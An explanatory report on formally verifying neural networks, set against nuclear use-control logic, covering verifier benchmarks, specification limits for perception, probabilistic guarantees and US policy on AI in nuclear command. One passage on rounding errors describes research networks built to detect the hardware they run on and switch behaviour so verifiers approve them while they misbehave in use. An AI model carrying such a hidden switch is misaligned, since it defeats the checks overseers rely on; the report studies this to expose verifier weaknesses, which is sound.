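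When engineers discover that a requirement is missing, they can add it and run the search again. For a controller as small as the toy, the search takes a fraction of a second, and the new result covers every behavior of the model. This works only if engineers can write the missing requirement as a formula, which nobody knows how to do for a task such as recognizing a missile launcher in a photograph.

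## Why a neural network's input space resists exhaustive checking

A neural network on a digital computer is a finite machine, like a controller. If it stores nothing between pictures, it has only one state, so an engineer could in principle verify it by trying every possible picture.

In practice, there are far too many possible inputs to check each one. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, contains 150,528 color values, three for each pixel. At 8 bits per value, that is 1,204,224 bits, so there are 2^1,204,224, or about 10^362,508, possible images.

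Size alone does not rule out exhaustive checking, though, since engineers have analyzed control logic with about 10^61 states. A program that takes the same images and reports whether the red value of the top left pixel is above 100 has 10^362,508 possible inputs. But a single comparison divides them into two groups, and the program gives the same answer for every image in a group, so checking one image from each is enough.

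Control logic usually depends only on how its inputs compare with a few thresholds. In the Weapons Control Panel, for instance, seven intervals could replace infinitely many pressure readings. A trained network's inputs do not fall into a comparably small number of groups.

Most networks that researchers verify consist largely of ReLU units (rectified linear units). Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and adds up the results, usually with a constant. If the sum is positive, the unit is active and outputs the sum. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. So a unit also makes a comparison, but between a weighted sum of many inputs and zero. In the Weapons Control Panel, subtracting one reading from another was enough to make the intervals inexact, and a network consists almost entirely of such arithmetic.

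The inputs of a ReLU network fall into groups, one for each pattern of active and inactive units, and within each group a linear formula gives the output. A network with 300 units has 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, conceivable patterns. How many of these can occur depends heavily on the number of input variables. If 50 units all receive the same five variables, at most 2,369,936 patterns are possible, because 50 flat boundaries cannot cut a five-dimensional space into more pieces. With 50 or more variables, all 2^50 patterns (about 10^15) can occur. Later layers divide these groups further.

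Some researchers look inside the large network for a smaller one to use as an abstraction of it. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) find sub-networks whose outputs provably stay close to those of the full network. The proof applies only to regions the researcher chooses, such as small neighborhoods around particular images. Sub-networks they found by sampling could stop matching the full network after tiny changes to an image.

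### Splitting a network into cases

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an example small enough to verify by hand. The network takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and should return the larger. It has three ReLU units:

- A receives x₁ − x₂
- B receives x₂
- C receives −x₂

The output is A + B − C. There are infinitely many pairs of numbers, but four cases cover them all:

| Case | A | B | C | Output |
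|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ > x₂ and x₂ > 0 | x₁ − x₂ | x₂ | 0 | x₁ |
| x₁ > x₂ and x₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ − x₂ | 0 | −x₂ | x₁ |
| x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₂ > 0 | 0 | x₂ | 0 | x₂ |
| x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₂ ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 | −x₂ | x₂ |

The output is the larger number in every case, which completes the proof.

Bollig then changes the weights to numbers more like those that training produces. A now receives 0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂, B receives −0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂, and C receives 1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂. The output is 0.24A + 0.84B + 0.97C + 0.07. For the inputs 3 and 2 the network returns 3.049, and for 4 and 9 it returns 9.026. Both answers are nearly right and satisfy the requirement that the output be at least as large as each input. For 4 and 93, however, it returns 92.79, which is less than 93 and so violates it.

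Splitting into cases reveals exactly where the network fails. When both inputs are positive and x₂ is the larger, A and B are active and C is inactive, so the output is

−0.0048x₁ + 0.9972x₂ + 0.07.

This is less than x₂ whenever 12x₁ + 7x₂ is more than 175. If x₁ is 4, the network meets the requirement until x₂ reaches about 18.1 and violates it for every larger value, so a tester who tried only small numbers would not see a failure.

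Bollig proves that an algorithm can determine, for any ReLU network, whether it meets a requirement that uses only linear arithmetic. This is difficult in practice because the number of cases can double with each additional unit.

### Bounds and branches

Verification tools avoid most of the cases through bound propagation. They start with the range of each input and calculate bounds on the output of each unit, layer by layer through the network. If a unit's sum is either positive or negative over the whole range, the tool does not have to split it into cases.

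The bounds can be too loose. Bollig's original network outputs the larger of its two inputs, so when x₁ is between 0 and 2 and x₂ is between 1 and 3, the output can't exceed 3. Over those ranges, x₁ − x₂ lies between −3 and 1, so A is at most 1, B is at most 3, and C is 0. Adding these limits gives an upper bound of 4, because the calculation doesn't account for the fact that A can only be large when B is small.

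A better method tracks how each unit depends on the inputs. Over this range, A is never more than (x₁ − x₂ + 3)/4, a straight line that equals A at both ends of the range of x₁ − x₂. Replacing A with this line lowers the upper bound on the output to 3.5. Splitting A into its two cases lowers the bound to the true maximum, 3. If A is inactive, the output is x₂, which is at most 3, and if A is active, the output is x₁, which is at most 2.

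The leading tools combine the two techniques in a procedure called branch and bound. As Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, describe it, the tool works as follows:

1. Calculate bounds on the output over all the permitted inputs.
2. If the bounds rule out a violation, this case is finished.
3. Otherwise, choose a unit and split the case in two, one in which the unit is active and one in which it is inactive.
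4. Do the same for each new case. The requirement holds if every case ends with a proof.

Like the rough models that Lahtinen used for reactor logic, the bounds can raise false alarms but, if the tool is correct, cannot cause it to miss a violation. They also greatly reduce the number of cases to check. For five small image classifiers, Ren and colleagues report search trees of 163 to 2,535 cases, a tiny fraction of the conceivable patterns. Their own method splits several units at once and skips intermediate cases, which reduced the average time by 17% to 30%.

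### How hard the worst cases are

No known method can verify every neural network quickly. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but finding one, or showing that none exists, may take time that grows exponentially with the network's size.

Verifying a neural network can be as hard as solving a logic puzzle, because the puzzle can be turned into a network. A typical puzzle asks for values of yes/no variables that satisfy a long list of conditions, such as "a or b or not c". The network has one input per variable and one unit per condition. In this example, the unit receives 1 − a − b − (1 − c), so it outputs 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. Other units rule out inputs other than 0 and 1. The network's output is 1 minus the number of failed conditions,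 so it can reach 1 only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and nobody has found a method that does.

VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, included 100 puzzles of this type in 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that four tools solved all of them, although the largest had 100 variables and thus about 10^30 combinations of values. An individual problem can be easy to solve even if it belongs to a class that is hard in the worst case.

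Having finitely many inputs does not make a network easier to verify, and in theory it can make it harder. Developers often quantize a network, which means storing its weights and intermediate values as small whole numbers. A quantized network has finitely many inputs, whereas the idealized version that Katz and colleagues studied accepts any real numbers. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić showed in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2021) that verifying quantized networks exactly, bit by bit, is PSPACE-hard. This means it is at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists believe that this class contains much harder problems than the NP-complete ones. Rounding after each step disrupts the linear formulas that make case splitting work.

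However, the same theory does not distinguish networks from control logic, because deciding whether a controller can reach a forbidden state is also PSPACE-complete when formulas describe the controller, as in symbolic model checking. The two differ in practice because designers of use-control logic can keep their designs far from the worst case, while training a network produces whatever weights fit the data.

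### The collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues also introduced the oldest standard test for these tools, a set of 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 hidden units in six layers and receives five measurements, including the distance to the other aircraft and the relative speeds and angles. It scores five pieces of advice: weak left turn, strong left turn, weak right turn, strong right turn, and "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

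These networks very nearly met two of the preconditions for verifying control logic. Their inputs were five numbers with known ranges, and people could write down what the networks must not do. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025), the engineers who designed the software wrote nine properties. One is that if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". In a verification tool, this property is expressed as a range for each of the five measurements and a condition on the scores. But the properties cover only certain kinds of encounter, so a network could satisfy all of them and still give bad advice elsewhere.

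In 2017, checking a property took anywhere from seconds to days, and some checks never finished. The 2026 competition used ten properties, which made 186 combinations of property and network. Each combination had a limit of 116 seconds, and three tools solved all 186. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, usually took less than three seconds, though one problem took about 13.

The tools proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47. Correcting such a failure is harder than finding it. An engineer could fix the planted fault in the toy controller by correcting one rule, but a network has no such rule, so developers typically have to retrain it and then verify all its properties again.

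### What the 2026 competition solved

Verification has advanced well beyond ACAS Xu. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams and 16 main sets of problems, and the 2026 competition had eleven teams and 24 sets. That year, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and calculates bounds but never splits cases, solved 46%.

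The table gives α,β-CROWN's results for some of these sets:

| Network's task | Weights | Inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Small images, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Small images, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 36 of 45 |
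| Full-size photographs (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, just as the number of states was for reactor logic. The largest network in the table has about 2,000 times as many weights as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved every problem involving it. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, use operations that are more complicated than ReLU and harder to bound. The contestants also choose the problems, and for several sets they removed those that a basic method could already solve. Tools solved 36 of the 45 traffic-sign problems, all by finding counterexamples, and proved the property for none.

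Most of the image problems concern local robustness, the property that the network's answer stays the same when a given image changes by less than a set amount. A proof of local robustness covers more images than any amount of testing could, but only a tiny fraction of all possible images. Suppose that each of the 150,528 color values in a photograph may go up or down by one step on its scale of 0 to 255. A single proof then covers about 3^150,528, or 10^71,820, images, but covering every possible image would take at least 10^290,687 such proofs.

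Most of those images are meaningless noise that no camera will ever produce, so a check would only need to cover the realistic ones. But Cordeiro and colleagues point out that usually nobody has a precise mathematical definition of which inputs are realistic. Researchers usually check a small region around each training example instead, which leaves out every realistic image that is not very close to a training example.

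When a network has few inputs, tools can prove requirements over their entire range. In one set of 12 competition problems, drawn from nine control tasks with two to six variables, tools had to determine whether a safety condition holds everywhere within fixed limits. Three tools solved all 12. This fits a wider pattern described in *From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026), in which small networks that steer a machine using measurements such as position and speed are relatively straightforward to verify, while few studies deal directly with camera images.

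Some researchers get around this by replacing the camera with a second network that generates images. In one set of problems, the network under test keeps a taxiing aircraft on its path. A generator turns four numbers into a camera image: the aircraft's distance from the center line, its heading error, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The generator and controller together form a single network with four inputs, and nine tools solved all 60 problems. But the result covers only images that the generator can produce. If it can't produce an image of a truck on the taxiway, the proof doesn't cover what the controller does when there is one. Engineers take the same risk when they restrict the inputs of a control-logic model, but it is much harder to list what a generator leaves out.

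Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, much as Sandia restricts how its programmers write code, but this training makes the networks less accurate. One competition network, which classifies small images into ten categories, was trained to tolerate changes of up to 2 steps out of 255 in each color value. It classified 84% of test images correctly, and for 66% the tool also proved that no such change could alter the answer. For a network trained to tolerate changes of up to 8 steps, the figures fell to 57% and 35%. Across six networks of this kind, 5% of 60,000 checks were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds each.

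### Mistakes by the verifiers

A proof is only as reliable as the tool that produces it. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 of the vision transformer problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The people who proposed these problems had removed most of those with known counterexamples, so the set may not expose tools that give false proofs, as Ladner and colleagues acknowledge. ACT's result deserves some suspicion because the tool received ten penalties on other problems for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, received 94 penalties, and α,β-CROWN received one. Vibecheck, which its makers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second and received none.

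The organizers eventually want each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, as Coq does for Sandia's proofs. For now, a counterexample is much easier to trust than a proof, because anyone can run the network on it.

### Rounding errors

Even a correct proof may not apply to the network in use. Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but computers usually run networks with floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. Each operation rounds its result, so the order of operations can change the answer. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, because the numbers the format can represent near there are 8 apart. Subtracting 100 million then gives 0, whereas subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. Graphics processors add up long lists of numbers in whatever order is fastest, which can differ between machines.

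Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect how the computer running them rounds and orders its operations, and change their behavior accordingly. A verifier can approve such a network even if it misbehaves on the machine where it is installed. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Some of these tools account for rounding in their own calculations, but they bound the output the network would give in exact arithmetic, which can differ from the output of the installed network.

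Szász and colleagues designed these networks to deceive, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a switch by accident. Accidental rounding errors matter mainly when an output is very close to violating a requirement. The competition organizers had to write special rules for such cases because a counterexample could be valid on one computer and invalid on another. But deliberate deception is a realistic concern for use control. The Air Force already requires independent reviewers to look for sabotage in its most critical software, and they would struggle to find a hidden switch among millions of weights.

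Control logic largely avoids this problem because it mostly stores and compares bits and whole numbers, which computers handle exactly. Where the order of operations could matter, Sandia's tools set that order before they analyze the code. Developers could do the same for a network by specifying the processor, the number format and the order of every addition, and verifying that exact calculation. But Szász and colleagues argue that such a proof is significantly harder to compute than one about the ideal network, and for quantized networks this is the same bit-by-bit problem that Henzinger and colleagues showed to be PSPACE-hard.

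## Why perception and judgment tasks have no complete written specification

Suppose engineers want a network to output "missile" exactly when a satellite photograph shows a missile. Most people would understand this requirement and could apply it to most photographs. But a verification tool needs a statement about the numbers that enter and leave the network, and "shows a missile" is a statement about what was on the ground when the satellite passed over. Engineers can translate the requirements for use-control logic into statements about its inputs and outputs. Nobody knows how to do this for perception, and for judgment there may be no agreed requirement to translate.

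### Requirements on the world and specifications for the machine

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separates three statements that people often confuse:

- The requirement, R, is what the customer wants to be true in the world.
- The environment assertion, E, is what is true of the world whatever the machine does.
- The specification, S, is what the machine must do at its boundary, stated only in terms of events and conditions that it shares with the world.

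R must follow from E and S together. In Jackson's example, R is that an elevator comes to the floor where someone pressed the button. The machine cannot observe the car's movement directly. It can only switch the motor on and off and read a sensor at each floor. Under S, the machine switches the motor off when the sensor at the requested floor comes on. Under E, that sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops, so it stops a quarter of an inch from the floor. Pamela Zave, a computer scientist who developed these ideas with Jackson, writes that for requirements the environment is "the only thing".

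Jackson allows a condition in S only if the machine can evaluate it from the history of the signals it shares with the world. "Do not arm unless a good code has arrived since the last reset" meets this requirement, but "output 'missile' if the image shows a missile" does not, because the network receives only pixel values. S would have to be "output 'missile' if the pixel values belong to the set M", with E stating that the camera produces values in M exactly when a missile is in view, but nobody knows how to write down M.

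M may not exist. If an inflatable decoy and a real missile produce the same pixels, any program that uses only the pixels must give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong about one of them. Similarly, no formula about a controller can distinguish a thief from an authorized crew if both enter the same code. Jackson describes a similar problem with elevators, where a customer might want a passenger's request canceled if that passenger gets out early. This requirement is easy to write as a formula, but no program can meet it with ordinary elevator equipment, because the buttons do not identify who pressed them. The customer needs different equipment, just as the satellite might need a heat sensor.

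Simple machines can have this problem too. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a panel light indicated that a valve was shut when it was open, because the light showed only whether current was flowing to the electromagnet that moved the valve. Engineers can fix such an error by defining "shut" and installing a sensor for the valve's position. In use control, designers can make "good code" a definite event because they choose the signals, but no designer can choose what an adversary's missiles look like.

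### Judging whether an attack is under way

Someone could usually settle whether a photograph shows a missile by visiting the site, but whether an event is an attack can remain open even when everyone has all the data.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system, Oko, reported that a ballistic missile was on its way from the United States, and later reported four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the reports false. He expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar had found nothing to confirm the warning. No missiles arrived. Investigators later concluded that a rare alignment of the satellites' orbits with sunlight on high clouds had caused the false alarm.

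Oko made an error of perception. It was wrong about a matter of fact, whether a missile had left the ground, because sunlight can resemble a launch. Petrov had to make a judgment. Engineers could turn part of his reasoning into an exact rule, such as "treat a warning of fewer than 100 missiles as false unless radar confirms it", and a model checker could verify that a program follows it. But experts could reasonably reject the rule, because an enemy who knew it could stay below the threshold by launching 99 missiles first. Soviet ground radar also could not detect missiles beyond the horizon, so it would have found nothing in the first minutes of a real attack either.

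If the five missiles had been real but a rogue crew had launched them without orders, some experts would call this an attack by the United States and others would not. More sensor data would not settle the disagreement, which is about what "attack" means and how a government should respond. In other cases the answer depends on what foreign leaders intend, which no sensor measures.

Jackson accepts that any rule for recognizing things in the world will have hard cases. Even a rule for "mother" has to settle whether stepmothers and surrogates count. The aim is a rule that works well enough for as long as the system is in use. For "attack", however, the hard cases matter most, because people can recognize a thousand missiles confirmed by several independent sensors without help.

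### Whether an answer is easier to check than to find

Bollig remarks that it is extremely hard to specify when a picture shows a dog, and that if we could, "we probably would not need a neural network anymore". *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) likewise describes the inability to specify clear requirements as the reason for using machine learning.

One objection is that an answer can be much easier to check than to find. To factor 10,403, a program has to search for two numbers, but to check the answer 101 × 103, it only has to multiply. The complete specification is that the outputs must be whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is the input. If perception were like factoring, engineers could write a short specification for a task they could not program by hand.

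Image classification has few possible answers, so a program that could check whether a label is right for an image could also be used to classify the image, though perhaps slowly, by trying each label until one passed. With two labels, "missile" and "no missile", a single check is enough, and with 1,000 labels it takes at most 999. This method fails for factoring because a large number has far too many possible factors to try.

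Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) prove in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that defining which images are similar is as hard as classifying them. Suppose a measure of distance always put two images of the same class closer together than two images of different classes. Anyone with that measure and one labeled example of each class could classify every image perfectly by choosing the nearest example.

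Bollig's "probably" is still needed, because a fast network would be useful even if a written specification existed but took an hour to evaluate for each image. A checker may also have information that the network lacks, such as a later photograph, but this settles only one case and does not provide a formula for all of them. People can also specify part of a task, as they did with the nine properties for the ACAS Xu networks, and researchers have proposed several partial requirements for images.

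### Local robustness

The most common partial requirement is local robustness. Cordeiro and colleagues define a network f as robust around an image x₀ if, for every image x,

‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε implies ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ δ.

The bars measure distance, ε is the largest change allowed in the image, and δ is the largest change allowed in the output. A verifier can work with this formula because it contains only numbers. But the formula does not specify the right answer, so a network that answers "no missile" to every image satisfies it. Researchers often start instead from a labeled image and require the network to give that label to every image within ε of it. This assumes that the label is right for all of those images.

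Tramèr and colleagues showed that this assumption can fail. They examined a network that classifies handwritten digits. For 87% of the test images, a proof guaranteed that the network would return the original digit as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The team then altered images of digits, within this limit, to look like other digits. The network's answers matched those of human readers on 60% of the images altered by an algorithm and on only 12% of those altered by hand. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed only that the network's answer would stay the same, even when the alteration had made that answer wrong.

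With a limit of 0.5, every image could turn into the same uniform gray, so a network that was robust around every image would have to give all of them the same answer. Lower limits are safer but cover fewer changes. When the team altered digits by hand, people changed their reading of 88% of them at a limit of 0.4 and 26% at 0.3. No single limit is right for all images, because pixel distance doesn't match what people see. In one example, replacing a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple changed the image by the same distance as adding random noise that left the bird in place.

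Engineers also cannot require robustness around every possible image. An image that the network labels "missile" can be turned into one that it labels "no missile" by changing one color value by one step at a time. At some point the label must change between two nearly identical images. In *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, Dai and Gifford (2021) prove that for any classifier of n-by-n images, and for all but one of its classes, a small change can alter the label of nearly every image in the class. The number of pixels that must change grows at most in proportion to n, while the image has n² pixels. This theorem counts all possible images, including noise, so a network could still be robust around realistic photographs.

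### Relations between outputs

Other requirements compare a network's answers to different inputs. Monotonicity requires that the output not decrease when one input increases and the rest stay the same. Designers of a warning system might require that one more detected missile never lowers the estimated probability of an attack. Designers of an image classifier might require that a photograph and its mirror image receive the same label. Bollig's example is fairness, which requires that a network that decides on credit not use sensitive personal features.

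Verifiers can check such requirements by joining two copies of the network into one, much as a model checker compares two copies of a lock to see whether its timing reveals the code. If the network is small enough, the proof can cover every input, not just those near the points in a dataset. However, Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the standard specification language for these tools cannot express such comparisons without special tooling.

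Comparing outputs with each other does not show that any of them is right. Suppose a network always labels missiles correctly, is robust around a set of photographs and treats mirror images alike. Swapping its two labels would make it always wrong but preserve both other properties. Monotonicity can rule out such a swap, because the swap would reverse the direction in which the output moves. But a network that returns the same probability for every input is also monotone.

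A relation can also be the wrong requirement. If a warning system reports more missiles than the enemy owns, each additional missile should increase suspicion of a fault, not of an attack.

### Images from a generative model

If a generative model replaces the camera, as the image generator does in the taxiing benchmark, engineers can write requirements directly about the world. They could require the network's estimate of the aircraft's distance from the center line to be within half a meter of the true distance at every position in a given range. In Jackson's terms, the generator is the environment assertion E, because it describes what the camera records at each position.

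But to show that the generator covers every image the real camera might record, someone would need a definition of those images, which was missing in the first place.

Engineers can sometimes calculate the images from geometry and optics instead. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, cite such models for road cameras, aircraft landing cameras and a racing car's laser scanner, but consider them hard to extend to visually complex scenes. A launcher under a camouflage net in a forest lacks the markings of known size and shape that a runway has.

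### Reliability measured against people

Hu and colleagues replace the missing definition with a measurement of human performance. They require that if a change to an image does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the network's either.

About 2,000 people saw images for a fifth of a second each and decided whether they showed a car. Some images were originals and others had one of eight alterations, such as frost, blur or a change in brightness. The researchers scored the visual change in each altered image from 0 to 1 and found the score at which people's performance fell significantly, which was 0.84 for frost. The first requirement is therefore that a network be at least as accurate on images with frost up to that level as on the originals. The second, which has its own thresholds, is that the network's answers stay the same, whether or not they are right.

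None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met these requirements with 95% confidence, although some came close. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, correctly classified 99.5% of the original images and 99.1% of those with added noise.

These requirements are much closer to what people want than a limit on pixel changes, and they cover alterations that are easy to see. But the check is a statistical estimate from random samples, not a proof about every altered image. It also compares accuracy before and after a change, so a poor network can pass. Hu and colleagues give the example of a network that meets the accuracy requirement even though it is right about only a third of the images both before and after the change.

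The thresholds apply only to one task and one type of image. For a second collection of much lower-resolution images, the frost threshold fell to 0.61. The method also needs people who can do the task reliably. If experts disagree about whether a set of warnings indicates an attack, the network has no human standard to match.

### Requirements on the whole system

Engineers can also state the requirement for the whole system instead of the network. For example, "The aircraft must stay within eight meters of the center line" concerns a physical position, which is easy to define. Engineers still need to know how often the camera and network report the wrong position, which they can estimate from labeled images.

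Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, did this for TaxiNet, a network from Boeing that guides an experimental taxiing system. Their method is as follows:

1. Divide the aircraft's possible positions into 15 states, from five ranges of distance and three of heading. Add an error state for an aircraft more than 8 meters or 35 degrees off.
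2. Run the network on labeled images and count how often it reports each state when the aircraft is in each state.
3. Replace the camera and network with these frequencies. Together with the rules for steering and movement, they give the probability of every transition between states.
4. Use PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, to find the chance of reaching the error state.

The model contains only the frequencies of the network's outputs, so the network's size does not matter. These frequencies depend heavily on the light. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91% of bright images and 54% of dark ones. In dark images where the aircraft was near the center line and pointing roughly straight ahead, the network classified the aircraft as turned to one side 621 times and classified its state correctly 499 times.

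The table gives the worst-case chance of error over two periods of 20 steps each, if the aircraft has at least a 90% chance of starting near the center line and roughly straight:

| Lighting | Chance of error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Random mix at every step | 30.7% |

The random mix has the same proportions of bright and dark images as the dataset. Engineers who had not separated the two would have calculated a risk of about 31%, ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for darkness.

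The team also studied a simulated model race car with a laser scanner. From a similarly good start, the car's worst-case chance of error was 6.9% over four right turns, 33.8% over four left turns and zero over four straight segments. Watson and colleagues warn readers to take the error probabilities from such simplified models "with a grain of salt".

They also prove a bound that holds when the order of the conditions isn't known in advance. It requires an assumption about where the aircraft is likely to be. This assumption must limit the chance of error in the next period to ε and remain true after every period without an error. It is like an invariant, but it constrains probabilities instead of states. The chance of error over k periods is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For bright and dark periods in any order, the team found such an assumption with ε = 0.306. The bound is about 84% after five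 periods, so it is valid but not very informative.

### Allowing for uncertain error rates

A detector that finds 90 of 100 obstacles may have a true detection rate of 85% or 95%. Watson and colleagues treat the frequencies in their data as the true error rates. Cleaveland and colleagues allow for this uncertainty in a study of a car that should brake when a network detects an obstacle ahead.

They divide the distance to the obstacle into intervals and calculate a range of plausible detection rates for each. They then widen each range, because the detector may perform worse at the far end of an interval than at the near end. PRISM calculates the lowest and highest chance of a safe stop that these ranges allow. To be 95% confident in the overall result with 40 intervals, they would need 99.875% confidence in each range, because 40 error chances of 0.125% can add up to 5%.

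Cleaveland and colleagues prove that, at the chosen confidence level, the true chance of a safe stop lies within the calculated limits. The proof assumes that they have widened the ranges enough. They estimate how much to widen them by fitting a standard curve to the data. They report that the assumption largely held in their experiments, but they have not proved that it holds for a real camera.

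They tested the method in a driving simulator with YOLO11, a widely used object detector. They collected 181,000 observations from 500 approaches at 6 meters per second. In 500 further runs, the car started 50 meters from the obstacle at 20 meters per second and crashed 330 times. The method correctly predicted this danger. Its limits contained the measured result for every interval width the team tried, while the limits of an earlier method that ignored the uncertainty never did.

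### Why these guarantees depend on a dataset

Such a result might be that, with 95% confidence, the chance of a collision is at most 1%. The 1% is a limit on how often the system fails, and the 95% accounts for the possibility that the sample of images was misleading. A proof about the toy controller includes neither number because it covers every sequence of inputs, however unlikely. The perception studies require both because there is no written definition of the right answer, so errors have to be counted on labeled examples.

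The counts apply only to conditions like those in the dataset, so they do not cover snow if the dataset contains none. A change of equipment can also affect accuracy. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a 6% difference in accuracy between versions of an image-recognition system once camera noise and image processing were included.

Demonstrating a very low error rate also requires an enormous dataset. If a network makes no mistakes on n independent test images, an engineer can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million, the limit for accidental detonation in a crash, would take about three million images without a mistake, and showing that it is below one in a billion would take about three billion. Successive camera frames are not independent because they look so similar. The braking study's 181,000 observations came from only 500 approaches,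 so they contain less information than 181,000 independent observations would.

Errors can also persist from one image to the next, but Watson and colleagues assume that the probability of each answer depends only on the aircraft's current state and the lighting. If a network misreads 5% of images independently, the chance of ten misreadings in a row is about one in ten trillion. But if glare on the lens causes the errors and lasts for ten images, the chance could be close to 5%. Oko reported five missiles in 1983, but the same sunlight caused all five reports, so they were not independent evidence.

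An adversary who chooses the inputs can make a network's usual error rate irrelevant. A network might misclassify one photograph in a million from ordinary satellite passes, but if an enemy finds a camouflage pattern that causes errors, the network could misclassify every launcher that carries the pattern.

No nuclear missile attack has ever happened, so developers would have to use simulated ones. The labels would come from experts, who may disagree about what an attack looks like.

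## What a proof still guarantees when a neural network supplies an input

Proposals for AI in American nuclear command mostly concern what happens before an order is given, not the use-control logic that receives the order. A neural network's output can still affect that logic, either through the people who read the output or through a direct connection. How much a proof about the logic still guarantees depends on which route the output takes and what the logic does with it.

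### Proposed uses and promises of human control

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* predicts that AI will appear first in early-warning sensors and decision-support tools. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several examples. In 2024, the defense contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. Other programs could recognize a faulty sensor. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans to combine data from satellites, radar and other intelligence and look for connections analysts might miss.

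Using AI for decision support would bring it closer to the launch order. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026) warns that leaders with little time could receive a list of possible responses devised by algorithms. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) wants the Pentagon to use AI to understand how conflicts escalate, but thinks reducing human involvement in launch decisions is too risky.

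It is hard to tell how far any of this has gone. Scharre and Depp write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" to the Pentagon's other uses of AI. But the commander of US nuclear forces, quoted by Kimball, told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to the command's mission. The two accounts may be compatible, because the commander was describing the analysis of large data streams.

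American commitments on human control come from several places:

- A 2024 law, which AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* reproduces, makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. It mentions the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle that carrying out the President's decisions requires "positive human actions".
- A White House framework from October 2024 banned the use of AI to remove a human from actions critical to "informing and executing" the President's nuclear decisions, as Breaking Defense's *How new White House AI memo impacts, and restricts, the Pentagon* reported. The United States repeated much of this wording in a 2026 report to parties to the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, promising to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases.
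- The American and Chinese presidents affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction*, written after July 2026, finds it unclear whether either country has acted on this.

A stricter rule was pending in late 2026. A Senate committee's draft of the annual defense bill would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon but would still allow its use in nuclear targeting (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill, while the Senate's had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

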